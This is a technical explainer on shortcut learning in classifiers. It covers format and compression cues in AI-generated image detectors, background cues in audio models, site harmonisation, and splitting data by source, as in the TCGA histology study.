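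They then mixed each call with background sound from another bird's territory. A classifier that relies on the call should give nearly the same answer, while one that relies on the background may name the other bird. Only the basic classifier for chiffchaffs recorded within one year became much less accurate. Smaller effects don't show up in accuracy, so the researchers also measured how much the mixing changed the classifier's probabilities. With an improved classifier, trained partly on calls mixed with other birds' backgrounds, these changes were about two to six times smaller.

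The improved classifier still recognised the silent stretches about as well as before, so testing on background alone would have missed most of the improvement. Stowell and colleagues therefore advise comparing background scores with scores on the calls.

Mixing also adds noise, which can lower accuracy even if the model doesn't use a shortcut. A useful control would mix each call with more background from the same bird's territory. If both mixtures lower accuracy equally, the noise is probably responsible.

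### Changing only the encoding

For file formats, the equivalent intervention is to re-encode a file and compare the model's two outputs. Grommelt and colleagues did this when they compressed the FFHQ photographs. BIAS-ID, the method developed by Ricker and colleagues, turns the comparison into a measurement. Let *C*(*x*) be the probability of "generated" that a detector assigns to image *x*, and let *T*ₗ(*x*) be the same image after a transformation at level *l*, such as JPEG at quality 80. The score shift is

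$$\Delta_{T_l}(x)=C(T_l(x))-C(x)$$

A positive shift is a move towards "generated" and a negative one a move towards "real". The next step averages the shifts separately over a set of photographs, *R*, and a set of generated images, *F*:

$$\overline{\Delta}_{T_l}(R)=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x\in R}\Delta_{T_l}(x)$$

and likewise for *F*. The overall sensitivity adds the two averages at each level, ignores the sign of the sum, and averages over the set of levels *L*:

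$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l\in L}\left|\overline{\Delta}_{T_l}(R)+\overline{\Delta}_{T_l}(F)\right|$$

The measure ranges from 0 to 2. Suppose a detector gives photographs an average score of 0.1 and generated images 0.9. If compression destroys evidence, both scores might move toward 0.5, to 0.3 and 0.7. The shifts are +0.2 and −0.2, which cancel. Another detector might treat compression as a sign of a photograph. It might give uncompressed photographs 0.6 and generated images 0.9, then give both 0.1 after compression. The shifts are −0.5 and −0.8, which add up to −1.3.

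The table gives the results for JPEG compression at qualities from 100 down to 10. Ricker and colleagues built the first three detectors, described at the start of the report, on the image encoder CLIP to test the method. The other six are published detectors.

| Detector | Average shift, photographs | Average shift, generated images | Overall sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, both classes randomly compressed in training | 0.077 | −0.030 | 0.053 |
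| CLIP, only photographs compressed | −0.489 | −0.571 | 1.059 |
| CLIP, only generated images compressed | 0.624 | 0.252 | 0.876 |
| B-Free | 0.045 | −0.093 | 0.075 |
| RINE | 0.149 | −0.148 | 0.150 |
| UnivFD | 0.063 | −0.073 | 0.151 |
| DRCT | 0.218 | −0.065 | 0.184 |
| SPAI | 0.099 | −0.222 | 0.275 |
| AIDE | −0.547 | −0.528 | 1.074 |

The sensitivity can exceed the sum of the two averages because the formula ignores the sign at each quality level before averaging. For the first detector, the averages sum to 0.047 but the sensitivity is 0.053. RINE's averages almost cancel, yet its sensitivity is 0.150, so its scores must lean towards "generated" at some quality levels and towards "real" at others.

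AIDE behaved almost exactly like the CLIP detector trained with only its photographs compressed. Before compression, its average score was 0.64 for photographs and 0.80 for generated images, so it wrongly flagged many photographs. Saving the images as JPEGs at quality 100 lowered these averages to 0.14 and 0.50. This shift towards "real" corrected many of the mistakes on photographs. Accuracy and AUC, averaged over all quality levels, both improved, so AIDE would have passed a standard robustness test.

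Ricker and colleagues suggest that AIDE reacts this way because it uses fine detail, which JPEG alters. But AIDE may instead have learned to use the file format as a cue, since it was trained on ImageNet photographs and Stable Diffusion 1.4 images, which GenImage stores as JPEGs and PNGs respectively. The large shift at quality 100, where JPEG rounds values only slightly, fits this explanation better than a loss of fine detail.

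A large sensitivity doesn't always mean that the training data were uneven, though. Some detectors may label an input "real" whenever they find no traces of a generator, as the music detector built by Afchar and colleagues seemed to do. If all compression did was erase those traces, the scores of generated images would fall from nearly 1 to nearly 0 while those of photographs stayed near 0, and the sensitivity would be close to 1. The shift for photographs is therefore more informative than the total, because lost generator traces can't easily explain it.

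A detector with low sensitivity to a transformation can still perform poorly. UnivFD's scores shifted little, but it separated real and generated images poorly under compression. A low sensitivity also applies only to the transformation tested. All six published detectors reacted to rotation, and converting generated images to greyscale lowered SPAI's average score for those images by 0.86.

The test needs starting images that haven't been compressed before, because a JPEG in the baseline already contains the cue. It doesn't need many images, since 500 per generator gave results close to those from 1,000. It can't test for cues in the content, because re-encoding leaves the content unchanged. For such cues, *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) uses an image generator to edit only the suspected feature and then measures the change in the classifier's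 confidence.

### Testing where the association is absent or reversed

The fifth test uses new data in which the cue no longer goes with the label. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, set up five such cases with AudioSet, a collection of labelled sounds. In one, every training clip of applause also contained laughter. They tested the network on applause with and without laughter and kept the clips of other sounds the same. They also trained a control network on clips without the accompanying sound. The scores average the share of target clips and the share of other clips that the network classified correctly:

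| Target and accompanying sound | Paired training, tested with the sound | Paired training, tested without | Control, tested with the sound | Control, tested without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | 0.801 | 0.899 |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | 0.845 | 0.762 |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | 0.813 | 0.807 |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | 0.829 | 0.829 |
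| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | 0.821 | 0.856 |

The drop after paired training was statistically significant for every target except the dog. For liquid sounds, the control did equally well on both sets of clips, so the 0.268 drop is strong evidence of a shortcut. For birds, the control also did 0.083 worse without wind. The clips without wind may be harder, which could account for nearly half of the 0.176 drop.

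Data from another hospital or website rarely allow such a clean comparison, because many things change at once. If the score drops, something failed to transfer, but the test can't identify what. An unchanged score is reassuring only if the suspected association is absent from the new data. Reversing the association gives clearer evidence, because a model that relies on the cue can then score below chance, as some of the lie-detection probes did.

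### What heat maps can miss

All these tests require the developer to suspect a cue, except testing on data from a new source, which can reveal a failure but not its cause. Explanations of a model's decisions may reveal cues that nobody suspected, as the heatmaps did with the source tags on PASCAL VOC's horse pictures. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* lists such explanations as one of four main approaches to detection, alongside performance tests, perturbations and causal analysis.

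Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether heat maps reveal what a network relies on. They trained networks on X-rays and dog photographs so that each relied on a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. Heat maps usually highlighted the tag when it was present, but they also highlighted it for networks that ignored it. Heat maps didn't reliably reveal the blur.

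The researchers also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants who hadn't been told about possible cues didn't conclusively reject the faulty networks, whichever explanation they received. Among those who had been told, only participants using a method that tests for a named concept conclusively rejected them. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives a more optimistic view of some explanations and proposes a way to compare how well they expose unknown cues.

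Compression is likely to be even harder to find with a heat map than blur in one part of a picture. The map shows where the evidence is, but not what it is. If every 8 × 8 pixel block contributes to the decision, the map may be almost uniform. If JPEG leaves stronger traces in a dog's fur than in a plain wall, the map may highlight the dog, and the network will appear to be using the right evidence.

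Some methods therefore measure the importance of frequencies instead of locations. *Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020) argues that single pixels and moments of sound carry little information, and assigns importance to levels of detail as well as positions. In *Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution for Diverse Modalities and Models* (2024), Liu, Zhang and colleagues remove frequency components and report patterns that ordinary heat maps miss. *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation* (2025) finds that time and frequency explanations of the same model can disagree, so a developer may need both.

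Another approach is to look for patterns across many explanations. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compares heat maps over a whole dataset, but describes the result as correlational evidence. Bolaños and colleagues search for recurring sounds. They mask 100-millisecond segments of a recording to find those that most affect the classifier, then silence the rest. Six audio-language models describe what remains, and a text model looks for descriptions that recur across 30 clips of a class. The researchers keep the descriptions on which at least three of the six models agree.

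The method correctly named laughter and both kinds of speech as cues in the networks described above. For the network that had learned to use wind, it reported only "Continuous Sound", and it didn't wrongly report the clock as a cue. But it also listed "Explosion" and "Beep" for applause in the control network, so a person still has to listen to the clips. The experiment didn't include codec or microphone traces. The closest case was wind, which got the vaguest description. Codec and microphone traces would be harder to find because they are present in every segment and the language models describe sounds rather than file formats.

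### A test sequence

A developer with a finished model can run step 4 first and return to the others if the scores move.

1. Before training, tabulate format, file size, dimensions or duration, compression setting, source and position in the file list against the label. Train a small classifier on each property, then on all of them together.
2. Apply the full preprocessing and train a classifier to name the source. If it succeeds, check whether every source contains every label. If each contains only one, collect more data before going on.
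3. Train the intended model and run it on silence, borders or background. Compare its score with that of always giving the most common answer.
4. Take about 500 lossless files of each class and re-encode them at several settings. Plot the average score shift for each class. For sound, swap backgrounds between classes, and within a class as a control.
5. Build a small test set with the association reversed, such as lossless photographs and JPEG fakes. Report accuracy separately for each combination of label and format.

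## Does giving every file the same encoding remove the problem?

The simplest fix is to put every file through the same pipeline before training. The developer opens all the images with the same software, crops or resizes them to one size, and saves them at one JPEG quality. For sound, the developer uses one sampling rate, codec and bit rate. The headers, dimensions and last compression setting are then the same for every class.

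The common setting should be the lowest-quality one in the collection. Converting all recordings to the lowest sampling rate removes the same upper band from every file, whereas converting them to a higher rate leaves some with the empty band described earlier.

Pandey tested such a pipeline on Chameleon, the benchmark whose photographs are all 500 pixels wide. Pandey gave each fake the dimensions of a randomly chosen photograph and the photographs' JPEG settings, so that width and height no longer predicted the label. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a detector trained on 162,000 generated images caught 84.0% of the original fakes but only 75.8% of the processed ones. In a control set, where the fakes were resized and re-saved in the same way but kept their own shape, the processing alone lowered the detection rate by 5.8 points. The other 2.4 points reflect both the lost size cue and the content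 lost in cropping, so most of the drop came from damaged evidence rather than from losing a shortcut.

### Why an earlier compression stays readable

Giving every file the same final encoding doesn't erase the effects of earlier processing. In the earlier JPEG example, a coefficient of 37 was quantised with a step of 10 and decoded to 40. Suppose a developer now saves every image with a step of 7. In an image with no earlier compression, 37 divided by 7 is 5.29, which rounds to 5 and decodes to 35. In the image already compressed with a step of 10, the coefficient is now 40, and 40 divided by 7 is 5.71, which rounds to 6 and decodes to 42. The two files have the same format and settings, but their coefficients still differ.

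A single 42 reveals nothing, because an original value of 42 would give the same result. The history shows up in the whole set of values. After a step of 10, only multiples of 10 remain, and the step of 7 moves them as follows:

| After the step of 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the step of 7 | 0 | 7 | 21 | 28 | 42 | 49 | 63 | 70 |

Few or no coefficients land on 14, 35 or 56, although coefficients in a picture compressed only once regularly take those values. Between the two compressions, the decoder rounds pixels to whole values, which moves a few coefficients to 14 and 56 but almost none to 35. A network can learn to detect such gaps by combining evidence from hundreds of blocks.

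A coarser final quantization step hides more of the earlier compression. For the coefficient in the earlier table, the step is 5 at quality 90 and 24 at quality 50. If the photographs were first saved at quality 90 and the developer then saves everything at quality 50, four or five of the earlier values round to each multiple of 24, so no gaps appear. However, quality 50 also removes much of the evidence that a detector of generated images needs. Cropping between the two compressions complicates the trace without removing it, because the old block grid no longer lines up with the new one unless the crop shifts the picture by a multiple of eight pixels.

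After Zhou and Wang re-saved all of their GenImage files at quality 95, the photographs had been compressed at least twice and the fakes once. Re-saving still helped separate format effects from other oddities. One of the methods they tested adds noise to an image and measures how much an encoder's output changes. Its AUC on Stable Diffusion 1.5 images was 0.408 before re-saving and 0.400 after, so the last encoding step probably didn't cause the below-chance score.

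### Matching the history, discarding the cue or randomising it

A better repair gives both classes the same sequence of processing steps, not only the same last one. Grommelt and colleagues did this for GenImage by compressing only the fakes, at quality 96. This was right because the photographs had already been compressed.

To match the files' compression, a developer must know how each one was compressed before. A JPEG header records the last compression but not earlier ones, and a PNG header records none. LSUN's photographs, which Rajan and Lee found to contain hidden WebP traces, would have appeared to be lossless files. Developers can avoid this problem by starting from uncompressed camera files and processing both classes identically, but few collections of such files exist.

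Sizes are also hard to match without side effects. When Pandey shrank large camera photographs to the size of the fakes, one detector's false-alarm rate depended on how much each photograph had been shrunk. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of photographs, the detector flagged 14.6% of those shrunk the least.

Another option is to discard the part of the file that carries the cue, as in the earlier examples of trimming silence from speech and removing frequencies above 16 kHz from music. This doesn't require knowing the file's history, but the discarded part may also contain real evidence, and the remainder may still contain the cue, as the trimmed speech recordings did.

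Random compression during training is more common. Each time an image comes up, the software saves it at a random quality, drawn in the same way for both classes. A photograph and a fake can then both end up at quality 62, but the photograph has also been compressed before. Suppose that every photograph has this earlier compression, that no fake does, and that 60% of the random draws are coarse enough to hide it. A network that can tell whether an image was compressed earlier in the other 40% of cases, and guesses on the rest, is right 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70% of the time. The shortcut is less reliable than before, but learning it still makes the network more accurate than guessing.

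The detector that Ricker and colleagues trained with random compression was only slightly sensitive to JPEG compression, which seems to contradict this. But their photographs and fakes all started out uncompressed, so there were no traces of earlier compression to hide. The experiment shows that applying random compression equally to both classes doesn't create a bias, but it can't show that doing so removes an existing one.

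Training on randomly processed images also mainly prepares a detector for the kinds of processing used in training. Pandey retrained a detector, randomly resizing and compressing every training image. Its detection rate rose from 72.9% to 85.3% on fakes enlarged by half, but barely changed on Chameleon's web images, going from 49.2% to 48.1%. False alarms on resized photographs roughly doubled.

### Making each fake from a photograph

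Developers can match most properties at once by making each fake from a real photograph. In *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images*, Rajan, Ojha and colleagues (2024) passed 179,257 photographs through the autoencoder of a generator related to Stable Diffusion, much as Afchar and colleagues did with music. Each copy keeps its original's subject, size and shape, but its pixels come from the same decoder that produces the generator's own images. They then trained a ResNet-50 to tell the copies from the originals. In a second version, they put each photograph and its copy in the same training batch and applied the same random crops and other alterations to both.

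The comparison detector, by Corvi and colleagues, was trained on the same photographs but with ordinary generated images, all 256 pixels square. It is the detector mentioned earlier that had learned to associate shrinking with photographs. The table shows the percentage of test images that each detector classified correctly. "Processed" images went through random compression, resizing, blurring and colour changes.

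| Test images | Ordinary fakes | Paired copies | Paired copies in the same batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images, processed | 98.4 | 99.9 | 99.5 |
| Stable Diffusion, processed | 77.8 | 86.5 | 88.1 |
| Playground, unprocessed | 82.1 | 94.9 | 99.5 |
| Playground, processed | 24.3 | 61.3 | 76.4 |
| FLUX | 3.2 | 9.6 | 25.9 |

All three detectors were trained with random compression and blurring, so the gains come from the pairing. Playground's autoencoder is similar to the one used to make the copies, while FLUX's is very different, and no version detected FLUX images well.

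The subject of the training images mattered little. When Rajan and colleagues replaced the photographs with 100,000 abstract patterns drawn by short computer programs, the detector still caught at least 98% of unprocessed fakes from each of six generators or generator families. But it recognised only 85% of real images, and it did worse on processed fakes than the detector trained on photographs.

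The pairs still differ in their compression history. The decoder recomputes every pixel, so the rounding that WebP or JPEG left in a photograph doesn't carry over exactly to the copy. This is why the paired detectors, like the older one, learned the WebP cue described earlier. The version trained on computer-drawn patterns, whose compression history the researchers controlled, was much less affected by WebP.

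Chen and colleagues found a similar mismatch with JPEG. Their autoencoder copies of photographs had more energy at the highest frequencies than the originals, probably because JPEG had removed that detail and the decoder filled it back in. The published detector SAFE flagged 93% of such copies, but far fewer once the researchers set the highest frequencies to zero. To remedy the mismatch, they replaced each copy's high-frequency coefficients with those of its original, then blended the two images in random proportions. With otherwise identical training, this raised balanced accuracy from 86.2% to 95.5% on GenImage with compressed fakes, and from 62.8% to 74.3% on Chameleon. These figures don't isolate the effect of matching the frequencies, because the remedy also blends the images.

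*Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports that autoencoder copies still have an unusual rise at the highest frequencies after JPEG compression at quality 60. The decoder therefore probably adds some of the extra energy, so replacing the band would remove a real trace of the decoder along with the confound.

Pandey was concerned about the opposite difference, that copies are smoother than their originals. Both descriptions can be right if the decoder loses fine texture but adds energy at the highest frequencies. To keep a detector from learning that smooth images are fake, Pandey added a blurred version of the photograph, labeled real, to each pair and saved all three images at the same randomly chosen JPEG quality. Without the blurred versions in training, one detector's false alarms on slightly blurred GenImage photographs rose from 5.0% to 29.8%.

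### Regenerating the photograph and replacing its objects

*A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues, 2024) describes B-Free, a method that uses more of the generator than just its autoencoder. B-Free gives each of 51,517 photographs from COCO to the part of Stable Diffusion 2.1 that normally fills in missing areas, but marks nothing as missing. The generator then recreates the whole picture through its usual denoising steps, which leaves traces at lower frequencies than the autoencoder alone does. B-Free also makes versions in which the generator replaces an object, and versions that restore the original background pixels around the generated object. This produces six fakes per photograph, or 309,102 in total. The detector trains on large crops and never resizes an image to fit the network.

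The researchers compared several kinds of training fakes, always with random blurring and JPEG compression. The scores are averages over ten test sets, except in the last column:

| Training fakes | AUC | Balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy on FLUX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated from a description of the photograph | 0.935 | 61.9% | 51.5% |
| Autoencoder copies | 0.946 | 80.7% | 64.0% |
| Regenerated photographs | 0.947 | 81.4% | 59.4% |
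| Regenerated, with objects replaced by the same kind | 0.980 | 92.2% | 87.5% |
| Regenerated, with all replacements and extra random alterations | 0.993 | 96.4% | 92.3% |

The detector trained on fakes made from descriptions ranked images almost as well as the one trained on copies, but its accuracy was much lower because it often gave real and fake images scores on the same side of the standard threshold. Random compression had not prevented this. Regenerating the photographs added little by itself, and the largest further gain came from replacing objects. One reason may be that restoring the original background puts real pixels, with their compression history, inside fake images, so traces of that history no longer guarantee that an image is real.

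Guillaro and colleagues also collected 1,400 copies of real and fake images that had gone viral. B-Free was right about 92% of the time even on copies posted many days after the original, while most other detectors stayed below 70%. Ricker and colleagues found that B-Free still showed some bias. Shrinking images shifted its scores, and it reacted more to JPEG on a second collection than on the first.

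Pairing is also limited because the fakes contain the traces of only one generator. *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025) repeated the autoencoder method and found that detectors worked well for generators with the same autoencoder but poorly for others. The traces can even be specific to one version of an autoencoder. Stable Diffusion XL's official files include two slightly different versions. When Pandey measured how little an image changes on a second pass through each, the test identified 7% of the generator's test images with one version and all of them with the other. This test involved no training, so a trained detector may depend less on the exact version.

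Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reduce the Artifact Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, tried to widen the range of traces with a second kind of pair. They degraded each photograph and restored it with SRGAN, a network that sharpens low-resolution pictures. Detectors trained on autoencoder pairs did better on diffusion generators, and those trained on SRGAN pairs did better on GANs, an older type of generator. Mixing the two sets gave a weaker compromise on several tests, so they trained two specialised networks and combined them. They attribute the weaker results to conflicting training signals, but the average similarity between the two signals was 0.015 on a scale from −1 to 1, which suggests they were mostly unrelated rather than opposed.

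### Harmonising measurements from several hospitals

Medical researchers can rarely match histories in this way, because they can't rescan thousands of patients on one machine. They try to correct the results instead. This is harmonisation, processing meant to remove differences between sites while keeping the signal. ComBat, one of the best-known methods, dates from 2007 and originally corrected for differences between batches of genetic tests. It works on measurements, such as the thickness of the brain's outer layer in each region, and models each one as

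$$y=\alpha+X\beta+\gamma+\delta\varepsilon$$

Here α is the overall average and *Xβ* is the expected effect of covariates, which are known facts about the person such as age, sex and diagnosis. The site contributes a shift, γ, and a scale, δ. What remains, ε, is the person's own deviation. ComBat estimates these quantities, removes the site's shift and scale, and puts the effect of the covariates back:

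$$y^{*}=\frac{y-\alpha-X\beta-\gamma}{\delta}+\alpha+X\beta$$

Suppose the model predicts a thickness of 2.5 mm for a healthy person of a certain age, and one site's scanner adds 0.2 mm and makes deviations 1.5 times as large. ComBat corrects a value of 3.0 mm from that site to (3.0 − 2.5 − 0.2)/1.5 + 2.5 = 2.7 mm. Shift and scale estimates from small sites are unreliable, so ComBat pulls the estimates for each type of measurement towards the site's average over all types.

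ComBat assumes that a site affects everyone scanned there in the same way, that the covariates have the same effect at every site, and that the model includes every relevant difference between the sites' patients. If one hospital's patients drink more alcohol and the model leaves out alcohol use, ComBat removes alcohol's effect on the brain as if the scanner had caused it. Like other methods that remove differences between sources, ComBat can't work under complete confounding, because the scanner's effect can't be separated from the disease's.

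ComBat also adjusts each measurement separately, so two sites can end up with the same average and spread for every brain region but different correlations between regions. A network could use those differences to tell the sites apart.

Corrections for image brightness are simpler. Souza, Wilms and colleagues (2023), in *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts*, tested histogram matching, which adjusts a scan's brightness values so that their distribution resembles that of a reference. They had 1,880 brain scans from 41 sites, 46% of them from people with Parkinson's disease. All the scans had already gone through a common pipeline that removed the skull, resampled the image to a resolution of 1 mm, corrected uneven brightness and aligned the brain with a standard one. A network then had to name the site:

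| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Scans after the common pipeline | 85% |
| The same scans after histogram matching | 85% |
| Maps of local stretching and shrinking, without brightness | 54% |

Random guessing among 41 sites would be right about 2% of the time. The maps record how much each part of the brain has to expand or contract to fit the standard brain, so they mainly describe anatomy. As a control, the researchers divided the scans at random among ten invented sites, and accuracy fell to about 10%, which is chance. The networks therefore needed real differences between the sites to do better than chance.

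Some of those differences were in the patients. Diagnosis and scanner type both contributed significantly to the results for all three inputs, and age did for the maps. The 54% may partly reflect real anatomy, such as the enlarged cavities of older brains, which a good harmonisation method should preserve. Histogram matching is also much cruder than ComBat. It equalises the distribution of brightness but leaves differences in sharpness, noise and spatial pattern, so its failure doesn't mean ComBat would fail too.

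### Preprocessing that creates a confound

Some attempts to fix the problem create a new link between the files and the label. Applying a processing step to only one class does this, unless the step matches something the other class has already undergone. Guillaro and colleagues trace awareness of this problem in image forensics back to at least 2013, when researchers noticed that the tampered and untouched photographs in a collection had different JPEG qualities. A step applied to every file can also create a link if the files already differ, as padding does when one class has shorter recordings.

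Harmonisation can also leak the labels into the data. Suppose ComBat includes diagnosis as a covariate, and the disease reduces the expected thickness from 2.5 to 2.2 mm. In the example, a healthy person's measurement of 3.0 mm became 2.7 mm. For someone recorded as a patient at the same site, the same measurement becomes (3.0 − 2.2 − 0.2)/1.5 + 2.2 = 2.6 mm. The diagnosis has changed a number that the classifier will use to predict the diagnosis. Over hundreds of measurements, these small differences could add up to a strong cue.

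To avoid this, researchers should estimate the ComBat model from the training data alone and correct the test data without using their diagnoses. If they leave diagnosis out of the model altogether and disease rates differ between sites, ComBat removes part of the disease's effect. A hospital absent from the training data has no estimated shift or scale, so researchers need some of its scans, though not the diagnoses, before they can correct its measurements.

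### An order of operations

The order matters because later steps can hide earlier differences from the developer without hiding them from the network.

1. Keep the original files and record their format, compression settings, size and source, since conversion erases much of this.
2. Set aside the test data before estimating any correction.
3. List the steps each class has gone through and reproduce the missing ones in the same order. If the history is unknown, start from uncompressed files or make each fake from a photograph.
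4. Decode everything with the same software and bring it to one size or sampling rate. Crop images rather than resizing them where possible, and choose the position of the crop in the same way for every class.
5. Apply the common final encoding, at a quality the classifier will meet in use.
6. Fit any harmonisation on the training data and apply it unchanged to the test data.
7. Add random compression and resizing during training, with the same random settings for both members of a pair.
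8. Repeat the source-naming and re-encoding tests on the finished files and the trained model.

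## What do splits by source measure, and what do they miss?

Even carefully processed files can give a misleading test score if the test data come from the same sources as the training data. A random split gives only an internal test, whereas a group-aware split by hospital estimates performance at new hospitals. Developers often use cross-validation with both kinds of split, dividing the data into folds and testing on each fold in turn after training on the others.

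### Six hospitals in three folds

Suppose six hospitals each contribute 100 X-rays. Pneumonia appears in 60 of them at hospital A, 50 at B, 40 at C, 20 at D, 10 at E and none at F. A developer could make three folds in several ways:

| Split | Fold 1 | Fold 2 | Fold 3 | X-rays with pneumonia per fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | about 33 from each hospital | about 33 from each hospital | about 33 from each hospital | about 60, 60 and 60 |
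| Grouped | A, B | C, D | E, F | 110, 60 and 10 |
| Stratified grouped | A, F | B, E | C, D | 60, 60 and 60 |

Stratifying means keeping the proportion of each label similar across folds. In the plain grouped split, the model tested on hospitals A and B trains on 70 X-rays with pneumonia, while the model tested on E and F trains on 170. A leave-one-source-out split makes each hospital its own fold and gives a separate result for each. But hospital F has no X-rays with pneumonia, so the developer can't calculate an AUC there.

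The software library scikit-learn offers all four splits, but its usual function for a single train/test split ignores groups, according to its *Cross-validation* guide. The library's stratified grouped method assigns groups one at a time and can miss a perfectly balanced split even when one exists.

Folds can also change by accident when the collection grows. If a developer shuffles the sources with a fixed random seed, the same seed produces a different split once sources are added, and old test data may end up in the training set. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) recommends calculating the fold from the source's name instead, so that each source stays in the same fold.

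### Choosing the group and tuning the model

Patients, devices and sites are often nested, with each patient scanned on one machine and each machine in one hospital. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, advise developers to decide first what will be new when the model is in use, and to group by that:

| New in use | Keep together | May still be on both sides |
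|---|---|---|
| Patients at a known hospital | each patient's images | scanners and hospitals |
| A scanner at a known hospital | each scanner's images | the hospital's procedures |
| A hospital | each hospital's images | scanner models that several hospitals use |

Grouping by hospital also keeps each patient's images in the same fold, unless a patient attended two hospitals. The developer then has to put both hospitals in the same fold or leave out some of that person's images. Collections with different names can share an origin. For this reason, Leinonen, Wong and colleagues merged several public databases of heart recordings (ECGs) before splitting by source in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (2024).

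The choice of group can determine whether a split reveals a cue. *bioLeak* (2026), a software package for finding leakage, ran simulations in which the data contained no real signal, only a link between the label and the batch an item came from. When the split kept whole batches together, the package's test detected above-chance scores only 2% of the time, because recognising a batch did not help the model predict the label. The test usually detected them under the other kinds of split, including a split by subject.

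The data used for tuning has to be split by the same groups. A developer tunes a model by comparing its scores under different settings, such as learning rates. If those scores come from the test fold, the final score will be too high. If they come from a random sample of X-rays from the training hospitals, the comparison favours settings that help the model recognise those hospitals. The final test at new hospitals is still fair, but the developer may have picked the wrong settings for them.

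Nested grouped cross-validation avoids both problems by splitting the training hospitals again. In the example, each training set has four hospitals, which the developer can divide into two inner folds of two. For each test fold, comparing ten settings takes 20 training runs and training with the chosen setting takes one more, so all three test folds take 63 runs. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) recommends treating the method of choosing settings as part of the algorithm, since results on unfamiliar sources depend on it.

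### Hospital signatures in The Cancer Genome Atlas

The best-known demonstration of splitting by hospital uses tissue slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA). *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) examined six cancers in more than 3,000 patients. Researchers had trained networks on TCGA slides to predict genetic mutations, survival and other properties, often without testing them on data from elsewhere.

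Howard and colleagues first trained networks to identify the hospital or other site that had submitted a slide. The average AUC for telling one site from the rest ranged from 0.964 for squamous-cell lung cancer to 0.998 for clear-cell kidney cancer. A network given only clinical data averaged 0.623, so recorded differences between patients explained little of the slide networks' performance.

They then tried stain normalisation, which adjusts the colours of each image to reduce differences in dye. The methods included two standard colour corrections and conversion to greyscale. Site recognition became somewhat less accurate, but the average AUC stayed above 0.85 for every method and every cancer. Colour correction did little to reduce differences in texture, such as the contrast between neighbouring pixels.

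To separate staining from biology, the researchers ran a simulation with 69 slides from one hospital. They altered the colours of 23 slides by at most 5% and trained networks to identify them. The networks did so with an AUC of 1.00, and still reached 0.934 even after greyscale normalisation. The researchers conclude that staining and other technical differences are the main reason networks can recognise a site. The simulation shows that such differences are sufficient, but it can't show how much they contributed in the real archive.

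### Preserved-site cross-validation

Howard and colleagues proposed preserved-site cross-validation, a stratified grouped split that they treat as an optimisation problem. Let *m*(*s*, *c*) be 1 if site *s* belongs to fold *c* and 0 otherwise, and let *n*(*s*, *f*) be the number of patients at site *s* with label *f*. For *k* folds, the method minimises

$$\sum_{c}\sum_{f}\left(\sum_{s}m_{s,c}\,n_{s,f}-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{s}n_{s,f}\right)^{2}\quad\text{with}\quad\sum_{c}m_{s,c}=1\ \text{for every site}$$

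The expression in brackets is the number of patients with a given label in a fold, minus the number that fold would have in a perfectly even split. The condition on the right puts each site in exactly one fold. In the six-hospital example, an even split would put 60 X-rays with pneumonia and 140 without in every fold. The plain grouped split is off by 50 on both counts in two folds, so its error is 4 × 50² = 10,000, while the stratified split has an error of zero.

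A computer could check all 729 ways of putting six hospitals in three folds. With 24 sites there are more than 280 billion ways, so Howard and colleagues used a commercial optimisation program to balance the labels across folds. It did this as well as an ordinary split in 32 of 58 prediction tasks. In seven tasks, all on colorectal cancer, at least one fold was more than ten patients away from balance, because fewer sites had contributed.

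When the researchers trained and tested networks with both kinds of split, the AUC was on average 0.069 lower with preserved sites. Of the 56 properties that networks could predict under the ordinary split, 51 had a lower AUC and 20 were no longer significantly better than chance. Some examples:

| Property and cancer | AUC, ordinary split | AUC, preserved sites |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry, breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |
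| Genetic ancestry, colorectal | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| RHOA mutation, head and neck | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| ALK gene fusion, lung adenocarcinoma | 0.637 | 0.417 |
| Three years without progression, squamous-cell lung | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| Mucinous tissue type, colorectal | 0.788 | 0.712 |

Results for properties that pathologists can see under a microscope, such as tumour grade, changed little or not at all. This makes it less likely that the grouped split had made every task harder. Stain normalisation reduced the share of predictable properties that lost significance from 35.7% to between 17.5% and 26.8%.

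A property that loses significance may still leave a trace in the tissue. Some of the mutations were rare, so their scores could change a lot by chance, which may also explain why some fell below 0.5. Scores could also fall below 0.5 if the network had linked a stain to a mutation and the held-out sites with a similar stain had fewer cases.

Howard and colleagues also looked for signs of the shortcut in individual predictions. The University of Chicago was the only breast-cancer site where most patients had African ancestry. Networks trained under the ordinary split wrongly predicted African ancestry for its patients significantly more often than networks trained with preserved sites. But the significance test was run on 2,206 image tiles from only 20 patients, three of whom had European ancestry. Tiles from one patient aren't independent, so this evidence is weaker than it appears.

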